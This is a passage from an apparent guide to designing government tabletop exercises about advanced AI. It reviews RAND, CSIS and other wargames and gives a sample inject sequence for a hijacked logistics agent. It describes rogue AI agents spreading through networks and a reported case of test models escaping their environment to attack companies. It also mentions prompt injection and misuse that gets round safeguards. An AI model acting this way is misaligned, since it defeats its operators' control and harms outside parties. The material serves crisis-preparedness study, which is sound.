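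Scenarios also become dated between play and publication. RAND published the Smith and colleagues report on 22 October 2025, when the crisis it described might have been only weeks away. The Centre for Future Generations, a European research institute, faced a similar problem while writing a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its staff revised the text to reflect major developments in AI and named April 2025 as the official cutoff for the content. A one-line cutoff date lets later readers see what the designers could not have known.

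### Games that follow AI over a longer period

An exercise with two turns set a week apart cannot test whether governments would prepare for a danger, because a week leaves them no time to do so. In *Intelligence Rising*, a game about competition to build advanced AI, the scenario covers years. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) report in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* on 43 games that three of them led between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each.

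Eight to 12 players usually form four teams. Two teams play governments, typically the United States and China, and two play companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, and then each commits to two policy actions of its own design and divides its research effort among AI projects, without knowing the others' choices. The facilitator works out all the results at the same time, using dice and a running score of each team's budget, "soft power", "hard power" and "cyber power". Teams may keep either their policies or their research secret. Every second turn includes an American presidential election, which the facilitator also decides with dice after considering factors such as unemployment and foreign interference.

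Research moves the teams along a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which earlier ones. In these games, one branch of the tree covers AI that models language and the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and reward in increasingly complex environments. The tree ends in systems that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. New applications along the way bring "concerns", harmful side effects that a team can reduce only by spending actions on them.

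TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour into play, the American team decided to block all computer chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. An export ban would hardly have time to take effect in a scenario that covers only one week.

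Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that governments mostly reacted to harms that had already appeared, and that teams commonly stole AI secrets from each other. "Global stability" typically fell from its starting value of seven out of ten to two or three by the fourth turn. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, they often defected. The best endings came from recognizing the danger early and building trust over several years. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the leading team the chance to delay its final system because of imminent safety concerns, but no team accepted.

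Some of these findings are stronger than others. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and create concerns unless governments acted early, which partly explains why governments were slow in play. The players' refusal to delay is more interesting, because they were free to choose and many of them worked on AI risk or were training to. But the game has victory conditions, and a player who holds back may lose. The evidence also comes largely from the memories of three facilitators, who had designed the game themselves and filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games.

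When the team designed the structured game in 2019 and 2020, it made AI advance faster than its own median estimates so that players would consider that progress might be faster than they expected. The team also chose fast progress because it keeps the politics familiar. If advanced AI takes 30 years to arrive, the designers have to invent 30 years of governments and wars.

By 2024 the designers thought that the game's accelerated timetable had been more accurate than the estimates they actually believed. This is a self-assessment, but they also cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which both experts and professional forecasters made AI forecasts for 2024 and 2025 that proved too low. The game was less accurate about which companies would lead, since it concentrates on large ones such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and its designers admit that small start-ups produced many of the leading systems.

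The AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit that forecasts AI, sets the opening of its tabletop exercise at a calendar date, April 2027. The exercise, described on the project's *About Us* page, takes four hours and works for eight to 14 people. When it opens, a US company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. The project starts there because it regards April 2027 as the last point in its written scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. It thinks major governments are unlikely to intervene earlier, and that afterwards they will consider extreme moves, which are much harder to foresee.

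The AI Futures Project has run the exercise more than 30 times. Most runs end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Every run includes cyber attacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the project's written scenario, *AI 2027*, which supplies the opening of the exercise. If a new group reaches an outcome similar to the scenario's, this only weakly confirms the scenario, because the group began from its premises.

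A fixed calendar date also gets closer each month. If a group plays this exercise in October 2026, the scenario opens only six months later. If no company looks likely to have such a programmer by then, the players may find the premise hard to accept. RAND avoids this problem by counting from the day of play, though this means updating the script.

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents a game about relations between states while AGI is developing and spreading. National leaders have to integrate AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. RAND needed a separate game to study this because a crisis exercise leaves most of it out.

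### Several futures side by side

Designers who do not want to commit to one future can write several. On 10 April 2025, more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society groups met in Washington to discuss AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The exercise text, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), describes four possible worlds five years ahead. They are based on two uncertainties: how far states will put AI into NC3, and what international norms and agreements will govern it.

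| World | AI in NC3 | International rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Widely used, but only people can order a launch | A declaration by nearly all nuclear-armed states |
| AI Arms Race | Spreading fast, including systems that update target lists by themselves | None |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Support tasks only, such as logistics and maintenance | Declarations and reporting, hard to verify |
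| Asymmetric Instability | Limited in the US and China, used aggressively by Russia, Pakistan and North Korea | No enforceable ones |

Combining two uncertainties with two values each would normally produce a world with little AI in NC3 and no rules about it. The designers replaced it with an uneven world, perhaps because it would have given participants in a workshop on AI less to discuss. Only the uneven world raises the question of whether cautious states should stay cautious when their rivals don't.

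Participants examined how AI would affect warning, targeting and advice to leaders in these four worlds. The method helps organisers find measures worth taking whatever happens, such as a safeguard that participants ask for in all four.

The text has a horizon of 2030 but no crisis timeline. Participants analysed a world already described to them and did not have to act in it hour by hour. Such a workshop can reveal that a state's procedures leave too little time to check a warning, but not what officials would do in the few minutes they had.

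Two weeks earlier, on 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry had met for a workshop in Ottawa. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota set out their five levels of AI for this workshop. They combined the levels with two other uncertainties: whether people can reliably control the systems, and whether many developers, two or only one are at the frontier. That gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 possible futures, far too many to cover in a day.

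Cass-Beggs and da Mota kept five scenarios. In one, AI stalls at about its present level. In another, users control advanced AI that falls short of human ability, but society has become dangerously dependent on it. The other three involve superintelligence: rival powers each control one, a single power controls the only one, or nobody controls it. They left out a world with AI at roughly human level because they expect that stage to be brief. They argue that once one such system exists, its owner can run many copies at high speed and soon develop more capable AI. Readers who doubt this will think an important case is missing, since governments might spend years with AI at about that level.

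### What a wrong capability assumption costs

A label such as "advanced AI" is too vague for a script because each player will imagine something different. Designers can instead describe the tasks an AI agent can complete alone. METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate.

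The horizon has been growing roughly exponentially. If it doubles every *d* months, it grows in *t* months by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time at about seven months since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure that requires an 80 per cent success rate. The following table starts from a 16-hour task and rounds the institute's figure to four months.

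| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months | A 16-hour task becomes, after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3-fold | 6-fold | 95 hours, over two working weeks |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 23-fold | 362 hours, about nine working weeks |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 71-fold | Over 1,100 hours, more than half a working year |

If the length of task an agent can complete doubles every four months rather than every seven, the agent in an 18-month scenario can handle tasks almost four times as long. An intruder's agent that can carry out nine weeks of skilled work could prepare an attack that an agent limited to two weeks could not.

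An error in the assumed doubling time shifts the date when the threat arrives. Suppose the ministry assumes that the horizon doubles every seven months and writes a scenario set 18 months ahead. If the horizon really doubles every four months, it will reach the scenario's 6-fold increase in about ten months, and the threat will arrive eight months early. If the ministry instead assumes four months and the true figure is seven, it will have prepared for a 23-fold increase that takes 31 months to arrive.

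The starting point is uncertain too. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, and the strongest systems had reached that length by then. If the real figure today were 32 hours, every number in the last column would double, which is the same as moving the scenario forward by one doubling time, or four to seven months. Using the wrong growth rate causes a larger error over 18 months.

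A long time horizon on test tasks also doesn't prove that an agent could take over a well-defended network, where one mistake may alert the defenders. Designers can't derive the scenario's threat from the calculation. It is most useful for checking whether the AI they describe is consistent with the date they chose, which a technical reviewer can do in a few minutes.

### A likely scenario or a severe one

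Cass-Beggs and da Mota preferred extreme scenarios, regardless of likelihood, because governments find these harder to handle and tend to neglect them. They consider it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence, but they included two worlds in which people do because some companies and policymakers are hoping for that outcome. They argue that even a 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence appearing within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan, because the consequences would be so large.

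This is a good argument for having a plan, but it does not establish how much the plan should cost, because other dangers with a 5 per cent chance need the same officials and money. The argument also depends on a judgement of how bad the consequences would be, which nobody can measure in advance.

A severe scenario is also a poor way to find ordinary faults. If AI agents have already disabled the telephone network, the ministry won't discover that its duty officer's number is out of date. In a likely scenario, the staff may cope, and the organisers then won't learn where the arrangements would break. A ministry should therefore begin with a likely scenario if it is rehearsing an existing plan, and use a severe one if it wants to know how much strain its arrangements can bear.

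If the budget allows several runs, the organisers can change only the capability assumption and keep the date, timeline and story the same. One group might face an agent that can do two weeks of work alone, and another an agent that can do nine weeks. If only the group with the stronger agent gets into trouble, the case for a remedy depends on a forecast of fast progress, and the organisers should say so when they recommend the remedy.

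Severe scenarios tend to provoke arguments about whether they could happen. The Institute for Security and Technology urged its participants not to "fight the scenario" and to suspend disbelief within reason. This was sensible with only one day available, but an expert who objects may have noticed a real mistake, and the instruction could keep her quiet. The institute let participants raise such objections by asking each group what was missing from its world. In a two-hour exercise, the organisers could hand out cards for objections and read them after play.

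### Mistaking a date for a forecast

Adding a month and year to a scenario makes it more convincing but less probable, as other details do. If a scenario contains five details, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. Yet people often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983.

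Readers also need to know why designers chose a particular date, because their reasons differ. RAND's researchers chose 12 to 18 months to suit what they wanted to explore. Cass-Beggs and da Mota picked 2030 for convenience and say that another year would do. The AI Futures Project gives April 2027 as part of a prediction and has offered to bet with people who disagree with its forecasts. It also calls predicting the course of superhuman AI an "impossible task" and wrote a second, more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises.

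Other designers warn readers not to treat their scenarios as predictions or fact. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026), from the Canadian government's foresight office, offers its four scenarios "not as predictions" but as tools for questioning assumptions. The Institute for Security and Technology asks readers not to view its worlds as fact. Such warnings are easily lost when others retell the story. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a news article about *Intelligence Rising*, reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition in AI. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game to represent conditions resembling a race, so it can show what players do in a race but offers no evidence on whether the real world is in one.

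Organisers can make the mistake less likely by writing "Day 1" and "Day 8" in the briefing and explaining separately that the events take place about a year from now. They would still have to tell the players which laws and forces exist. In the after-action report, they can also state why they chose the date and what probability, if any, they attach to the events. If they never estimated one, saying so would prevent much misquotation.

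### Reasoning backwards from the crisis

Backcasting means starting from a future event and working back to the decisions that could have led to it or prevented it. RAND's older exercises did this in their "Day Before" step, and some of the AGI groups did it at the end of play. In two of the runs that Smith and colleagues report, players used this time to discuss building shutdown switches into networked machines, and raised concerns about security and civil rights.

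The Institute for Security and Technology put its backcasting near the beginning. Before considering what a future world would mean for warning or targeting, participants had to name the eight to ten decisions or events between 2025 and 2030 needed for it to emerge. At that point, people still have an open mind about how the world came about, but they don't yet know which of its features matter most. RAND's players, by contrast, knew exactly what had hurt them and were probably inclined to concentrate on preventing that particular attack.

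Participants can also take their answer from the scenario text. In both of the institute's stable worlds, states became careful after near misses involving AI. Participants who accept that history will probably list a frightening accident among the necessary events, and readers of the notes may then conclude that states cooperate only after a scare. A facilitator could ask each group to find a second route to the same world without the accident. An event that appears on both routes is more likely to be necessary.

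To turn backcasting into a plan, the organisers need the setting date and an estimate of how long each preventive measure takes. Suppose the ministry's players recommend three measures after playing through a crisis set 18 months ahead. The last column below shows what happens if, as in the earlier calculation, AI improves faster than the designers assumed and the threat arrives after ten months.

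| Measure | Time needed | Latest start for a crisis in 18 months | Latest start for a crisis in 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an official who can order a shutdown | 1 month | 17 months from now | 9 months from now |
| Amend the contractor's contract | 6 months | 12 months from now | 4 months from now |
| Build a manual ordering system as a backup | 15 months | 3 months from now | 5 months ago |

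The backup is at the top of the list in the table, though the players would probably regard it as the least urgent measure because it is the most expensive and naming an official is so easy. If the ministry takes the faster estimate seriously, it should also ask for something cruder that it can finish in time, such as a weekly printed list of stocks and suppliers that clerks could use to order by telephone.

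## Building a scenario in which an AI system is hijacked

The ministry has a date for its crisis and a script in which an unknown outsider controls the logistics agent, but the designers still have to decide what the outsider can do with the agent and how anyone at the ministry would notice. A technology hijacking occurs when someone or something other than the rightful operator gains control of a technology. This can happen in several ways, each of which gives the players a different decision to make.

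### Forms of hijacking

A thief can steal an AI model by copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training. RAND describes weights as encoding a model's core capabilities, so anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. People can also misuse a model without stealing it, by using it as ordinary customers and getting round its safeguards. ThreatBeat reports that in November 2025 the AI company Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's programming tool in this way against about 30 targets.

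A remote takeover affects machines that move or that control physical things, such as drones, delivery robots and water pumps. RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (April 2025), quoted in The Sociable, warns that robots might be "one software update or hack away" from a kind of insurgency.

Corrupted data is harder to notice. A decision aid is software that advises people, for example on which cargo to send first. If an intruder alters its records, the aid still works as its makers intended but gives bad advice.

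An AI agent may also act without authorization when no outsider is involved. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and attacked other companies to complete a narrow task. Just Security treats this as an accident.

| Form | What the operator still controls | Decision for the players |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen model | Its own copy, but not the thief's | Whether to warn possible victims or act against the thief first, since nobody can take the copy back |
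| Misused model | The model and its users' accounts | How much harm justifies restricting a service that lawful users need |
| Machines taken over remotely | The power supply, and perhaps some of the machines | Which machines to switch off, including healthy ones |
| Corrupted data | The decision aid itself | Whether to keep using it, and which past decisions to check |
| Agent acting without authority | Perhaps the computers it runs on | How to stop it, and whom to ask for help |

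These forms can look alike at first. If spare parts fail to arrive, an intruder may have taken over the ministry's agent, someone may have altered the stock records, or the agent may have done something nobody asked for. Designers can use this confusion, provided they have chosen one cause and the control staff know which it is.

### Five steps from an asset to a script

The designers begin by naming one particular system as the asset, along with its operator, the people who depend on it and the other systems it can reach, because "a military AI" is too vague. In Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, the security researcher Brian Donohue says that a good threat scenario needs knowledge of how the organisation stores and uses its data. The ministry's agent reads stock records, orders parts from suppliers and books lorries, but it cannot pay invoices, so the designers can rule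 out a plot about stolen money.

Next, the designers decide what the operator has lost and record it in a paragraph that only the control staff see. It should state who has control, since when, what they can do with it and what would end it. In the ministry's case, an outsider might have obtained an administrator's password nine days before the scenario opens. He can change delivery addresses, priorities and stock records. Locking the account would shut him out, but the altered records would remain. If the designers skip this paragraph, two groups may face different intruders without anyone noticing.

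The third step is to decide what players can see and when. For each fact in the paragraph, the designers choose the inject that first reveals it, and perhaps a question players could ask to learn it sooner. The injects should reveal enough that players don't spend the session guessing, but not so much at once that they never have to decide under uncertainty. Designers should also include the source of each inject and how reliable it is, because players will ask.

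Each inject also needs a label marking it as part of an exercise. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes how, on 9 November 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario went out by mistake beyond the headquarters of the North American air defence command. American fighter aircraft, none carrying nuclear weapons, took off in response. Checks showed in less than six minutes that the warning was false. The article also warns that an AI assistant may drop the label when summarising an exercise report, and a second assistant may then pass the summary on as fact. A label in the text of each inject is more likely to survive copying than one on the cover sheet.

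Fourth, the designers list the responses available to the players, with how long each one takes, who can order it and what it would disrupt. At least two of the responses should be defensible. If an engineer can shut the intruder out in five minutes without disrupting anything, the players have nothing to discuss. The consultants whom Hurley interviewed also add practical obstacles, such as a failed tool or a chief information officer stuck in a lift. These are useful when they affect a decision, such as who may act in the officer's absence.

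Finally, technical experts who did not write the script should check whether the system could do what the script describes, whether its defenders would have noticed sooner, and how long recovery would take. They can do this without adding a working method of attack, which would be dangerous if the script leaked. "The intruder obtained an administrator's password" is enough detail for people deciding on a shutdown. The experts should also mark anything the designers exaggerated to make the discussion possible, so that the after-action report can mention it.

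### The Day After AGI series

RAND has used several of these forms in its Day After AGI series, part of a programme called Infinite Potential. In autumn 2025 Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year. They took more than 1,400 hours of players' time, or about 13 people per two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total number of runs in the hundreds.

Some scenarios involve no hijacking. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and an American company then claims to have already built it. The players wanted the government to be able to check both claims.

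Other scenarios begin with misuse. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants, who faced a pandemic after the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. One of their main disputes was whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, a choice that usually arises when a model is misused.

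RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI and job losses, then turns to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to identify those responsible in time to respond. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026. Its scenarios include Cyber Surprise, European Energy and Remote Control.

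A series of exercises can show whether players respond the same way to different scenarios, which a single exercise cannot. When players ask for rapid attribution in a scenario about robots and again in one about political unrest, the request probably does not depend on the details of either. This evidence would be stronger if different institutes had written the scenarios, but RAND's designers wrote all of them, and its analysts look for the same things each time.

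RAND pays for the series from its own income and from gifts, including some from the investor Jaan Tallinn and the foundation Good Ventures. It says donors have no influence on the findings. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also working through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banks, telecommunications or power supplies.

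### Robot Insurgency: machines out of control and no known culprit

Smith and colleagues wanted the Robot Insurgency scenario to cover both a very large cyber attack carried out with AI and the loss of control over a powerful AI system. They saw the two dangers as related because a rogue agent would have to act through computer networks, at least at first. They gave more weight to loss of control. The form that danger would take is unclear, but many people who write about it expect the harm to be very large.

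The first turn opens after a cyber attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers have struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power supplies. These are cyber-physical systems, in which software moves or controls something physical. An intelligence assessment reports similar attacks in other countries but does not identify who is behind them. The players have to advise the president on who is to blame, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

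All four groups discussed who the culprit was likely to be. The possibilities were China, a rogue AI agent, and terrorists. Smith and colleagues report how the players would have responded to each.

| Suspected culprit | What players wanted to do | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait | Adversary |
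| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | A member they would want |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | A partner they would need |

Washington could hardly mobilise against China in the Pacific while asking Beijing for close technical cooperation. The other two responses conflict less, since both could begin with the same telephone call to Beijing. The most urgent attribution question in this scenario is therefore whether China was responsible. If analysts could settle that quickly, the president could start on much of the response before anyone had identified the culprit.

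Mistaking an AI agent for a Chinese attack, or the reverse, would be harmful. If the president mobilised against China while an AI agent was spreading, he would lose the partner he most needed. If China had attacked American networks and he shared details of the damaged networks with it, he would be helping the attacker.

Players therefore looked for actions worth taking whoever was to blame, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. They named three: strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communication systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The term is slightly overstated, because these actions make sense under every theory of the attack but can still do harm. Isolating a data centre could cut a hospital off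 from its records, for example, and the players said they did not know what side effects their emergency measures would have.

The players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. Not knowing made them more inclined to respond aggressively and to take preventive action, even if it was disruptive. Uncertainty about the culprit can have the opposite effect. The Republic of Agora (2025) reprints a report on another set of exercises from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. In its scenarios about China and Russia, players held back from quick retaliation because they were not sure who had attacked. One player described this as having to "hurry up and wait". A designer who wants to study this tension should use separate injects to tell players about the culprit and about the next attack, so that the notes show which one changed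 their minds.

In all four runs, players wanted to shut down machines that the attacker might have infected, but they doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. Private companies own most of these machines, and foreign companies made many of the robots. Some players thought a shutdown switch would have to be physically built in, because an attacker who controls a machine's software could ignore a command sent through it.

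The second turn opens a week later, and the culprits turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls. They have spread through networks around the world and begun to act on their own, for instance by taking over factories. They have no known motives and do not communicate. The players now wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment over a wide area. The players also asked for an analysis of the agents' psychology, but the script contained no motives to discover, so they could do no more than ask. If the script had included a few records of the agents' past behaviour, the players could have tried to use such an analysis.

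Smith and colleagues sort the players' requests into capabilities and playbooks.

| Request | Kind | Raised in |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down selected machines, together with the companies that make and run them | Capability and playbook | All four runs |
| Analyse an AI agent quickly, including who made or owns it and whether it attacked by accident | Capability | All four runs |
| Counterattack against the agent | Capability | All four runs |
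| Restore finance, food supply and health care from backup systems | Capability | All four runs |
| Talk to China about rogue AI through a private channel | Capability | All four runs |
| Arrange international cooperation at short notice | Playbook | All four runs |
| Develop AI defences while under attack | Playbook | All four runs, by some players |
| Tell the public what is happening and how to help | Playbook | Two runs |
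| Communicate over networks that the agent has not compromised | Capability | One run |

They also asked for ways to deter states from exploiting the confusion, and for rules of engagement against an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks.

The request in the last row of the table deserves more attention than its low count suggests, because most of the other requests depend on it. In every run, players recommended a response that needed close coordination with companies, allies and civil society. Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. The other three therefore appear to have planned to use networks they might no longer have been able to trust.

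In both groups that discussed the public, players disagreed about what citizens should do. Some thought the threat might justify asking people to destroy dangerous machines as a form of civil defence. Others objected that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

Asking for a capability does not show that it would have helped. Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again with rapid attribution available to the players, or with better-protected infrastructure. If those groups argue just as long and make similar recommendations, the case for spending money on attribution weakens.

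### FlowGPT: a misused model with a government behind it

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, chose a more conventional hijacking for their exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In their scenario, based on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, criminals are using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyber attacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. Senior officials play the cabinet that has to decide what to do.

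Shamir and colleagues found that the government's support for the company made action harder. To restrict FlowGPT, ministers would have to admit that their oversight had failed and damage a business they had promoted as a national asset. They also could not measure the risk independently, so they had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. If FlowGPT had been an ordinary foreign product, the scenario would have lacked this conflict of interest, and the discussion would probably have lost its most interesting part.

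The players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so before responding they spent time debating whether they faced one or only a worse version of an everyday problem. Robot Insurgency opens with 26 deaths, which settle that question in the first minute. Opening with a disaster may be necessary to study how officials would respond to a crisis, but designers should avoid it if they want to learn when officials would recognise one.

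In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it on their own computers. The release removes the influence that ministers had over FlowGPT through its developer. The table below shows what that would mean for particular options, assuming that FlowGPT runs only on its developer's computers.

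| Option | FlowGPT | The open-weight rival |
|---|---|---|
| Close criminals' accounts | The developer can do it | Criminals need no account |
| Add safeguards | The developer can update the model for everyone | Users can keep the old version or remove the safeguards |
| Threaten to withdraw public money | A strong threat | No effect on people who already have a copy |
| Find out who is misusing the model | The developer has records | Nobody has complete records |
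| Test the model independently | Needs the developer's cooperation | The government can download a copy |
| Protect hospitals, power companies and other likely targets | Possible | Possible |

Testing is easier in the second turn because a government with enough computing power and skilled staff can test an open-weight model without permission. But all the options that depended on controlling the supply of the model are gone, so ministers have to rely on protecting the targets and catching the criminals.

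Shamir and colleagues list six priorities that players identified. Five would help in both turns: agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, regular reviews of cyber defences, independent technical staff, specific advice to the organisations most at risk, and international arrangements that can start quickly. The sixth, better information from developers in return for public funding and contracts, would help mainly with FlowGPT. A ministry that could afford only some of the six would have reason to start with those five. The order of the turns may have affected players, because they faced the open-weight model just after losing their influence over FlowGPT. A run with the turns reversed would show whether officials still valued that influence as highly.

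The scenario's premises were realistic by the time the report appeared in July 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) found that the AI systems of April 2026 made cyber attack much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, participants generally struggled with such tasks, and AI help made no statistically significant difference. Uren (2026) argues that freely available open-weight models have caught up with the best closed ones. If so, the scenario's second turn would already describe the present.

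### Red Kraken: from blocking ports to corrupting data

On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played the US government in an exercise against an AI agent, which played the Chinese government. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the agent, which gave the exercise its name and which CSIS had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. In the scenario, set in summer 2027, Chinese forces are in effect quarantining Taiwan, and US intelligence has seen signs that China is preparing cyber attacks on the transport networks needed to move US troops.

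Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets, which CSIS calls attack surfaces. Five were traditional: ports, maritime awareness (keeping track of ships), freight rail, airports and roads. The other five were newer weaknesses, many of them in AI: stolen login details, misinformation, manipulated sensors, logistics planning software, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. A side won a target by placing three more tokens on it than its opponent.

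In the first of three moves, the American team spread its defences between the two groups of targets. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days, while rail and air transport continued. In the second move, the Americans protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again and also targeted logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers with terminals and government customers. CSIS sees a precedent in Silk Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group. Microsoft reported in 2025 that the group had tried to break into IT suppliers and use stolen login details to reach their customers.

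By the third move, the American team was still defending a wide range of targets but had left AI-enabled logistics software unprotected. Red Kraken switched from stopping deliveries to corrupting the information that people use to plan them. It attacked the data and procedures that the software uses to forecast demand, schedule cargo and choose routes, including the steps where a person gives approval.

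According to CSIS, the exercise shows how China could slow an American mobilisation while concealing its intentions. The token rule explains part of the result. Suppose each side has 20 tokens, an invented number, and the defender places two on each of the ten targets. The attacker then needs five tokens to win a target, so it can win four. An undefended target takes only three tokens. Red Kraken also chose its targets after seeing where the Americans had placed their defences. Under these rules, any competent attacker would target whatever was left open, so Red Kraken's move to data is weak evidence of what Beijing prefers. The gap in the Americans' defences is better evidence, though from only one group in one game, because they could have protected the software but chose other targets.

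The players also chose what to defend without facing the hardest decision about corrupted data, which is whether to act on it when, for example, a cargo schedule looks wrong. CSIS recommends several measures that would matter at that point, including records of where data came from, backups that nobody can alter, a tested way to return to an earlier version of a model, and procedures for working by hand. To find out whether officials would use them, a designer would have to let the corruption succeed and reveal its effects gradually.

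### When somebody else holds a copy

Players who face a stolen model cannot ask its developer to close the thief's account, so they need other responses. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, provide questions to help governments choose a response to AI systems that can plan and carry out cyber attacks. The questions cover work with companies, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence. A designer can use these seven fields to check a list of responses for gaps. After a theft, police might charge the thief, the finance ministry might freeze the thief's money, and the trade ministry might restrict the chips needed to run the model. Intelligence agencies might look for the computers that hold the copy. The developer could tell defenders what the model does well, so they know which weaknesses to repair first.

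None of these measures undoes the theft. Even destroying the thief's computers works only if he has made no other copies, and players can rarely be sure of that. Most of the available responses only give defenders more time, and the scenario should let players work out how much they need. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, after a year the owner's newest model can handle tasks eight times as long as the stolen one can, provided the thief hasn't improved his copy. Defenders with access to the newer model may then find weaknesses that the thief's copy would miss. The extra time does not reduce the danger to hospitals and water companies that repair nothing in the meantime.

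This gives the designers a useful second turn. In the first turn, players learn of the theft and choose whom to warn. The second opens three months later, when someone uses the stolen model against an organisation that the players either warned or left out. A public warning reaches everyone, but the thief also learns from it that the owner knows. With a private warning, the government has to choose whom to protect and may later have to explain its choice.

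### An inject sequence for the ministry's agent

The following sequence is invented. It uses the ministry's logistics agent and the hidden facts set out above: an outsider has had an administrator's password for nine days and has altered deliveries and stock records. Injects 1 to 4 belong to the first turn and the rest to the second. With nine injects in a half-day exercise, players have about 15 minutes for each and an hour at the end for discussion.

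| No. | Fictional time | Recipient | Inject | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 1, 08:00 | Everyone | Three units have received no brake parts. The agent's records show that the parts arrived. | Whether players check the records against another source |
| 2 | Day 1, 08:30 | Contractor's engineer | An administrator's account changed 40 delivery addresses overnight. Its owner is on leave. | Whether the engineer tells the ministry at once, and whom |
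| 3 | Day 1, 09:00 | National cyber agency | A foreign partner has had a similar intrusion and suspects a hostile state, with low confidence. | Whether players name a culprit on weak evidence |
| 4 | Day 1, 09:30 | Everyone | The engineer can shut the agent down, restrict it, or leave it running and watch the intruder. A shutdown stops deliveries for four days. | Who can give the order |
| 5 | Day 2, 07:00 | Everyone | The result of the group's choice, in one of three prepared versions. | Whether players change course once they see the cost |
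| 6 | Day 2, 07:30 | Everyone | The intruder has been altering stock records for nine days. Last night's backup contains the changes. | Which past orders players distrust, and what they use instead |
| 7 | Day 2, 08:00 | Ministry's lawyer | The contractor claims that the ministry must give 24 hours' notice before suspending the agent. | Whether a dispute over the contract delays or reverses a decision |
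| 8 | Day 2, 08:15 | Deputy minister | You are boarding a flight and will be out of contact for six hours. Leave the table. | Whether anyone else has the authority to decide |
| 9 | Day 2, 08:30 | Everyone | A newspaper asks whether the armed forces have lost control of an AI system. | Who answers, and how much they admit |

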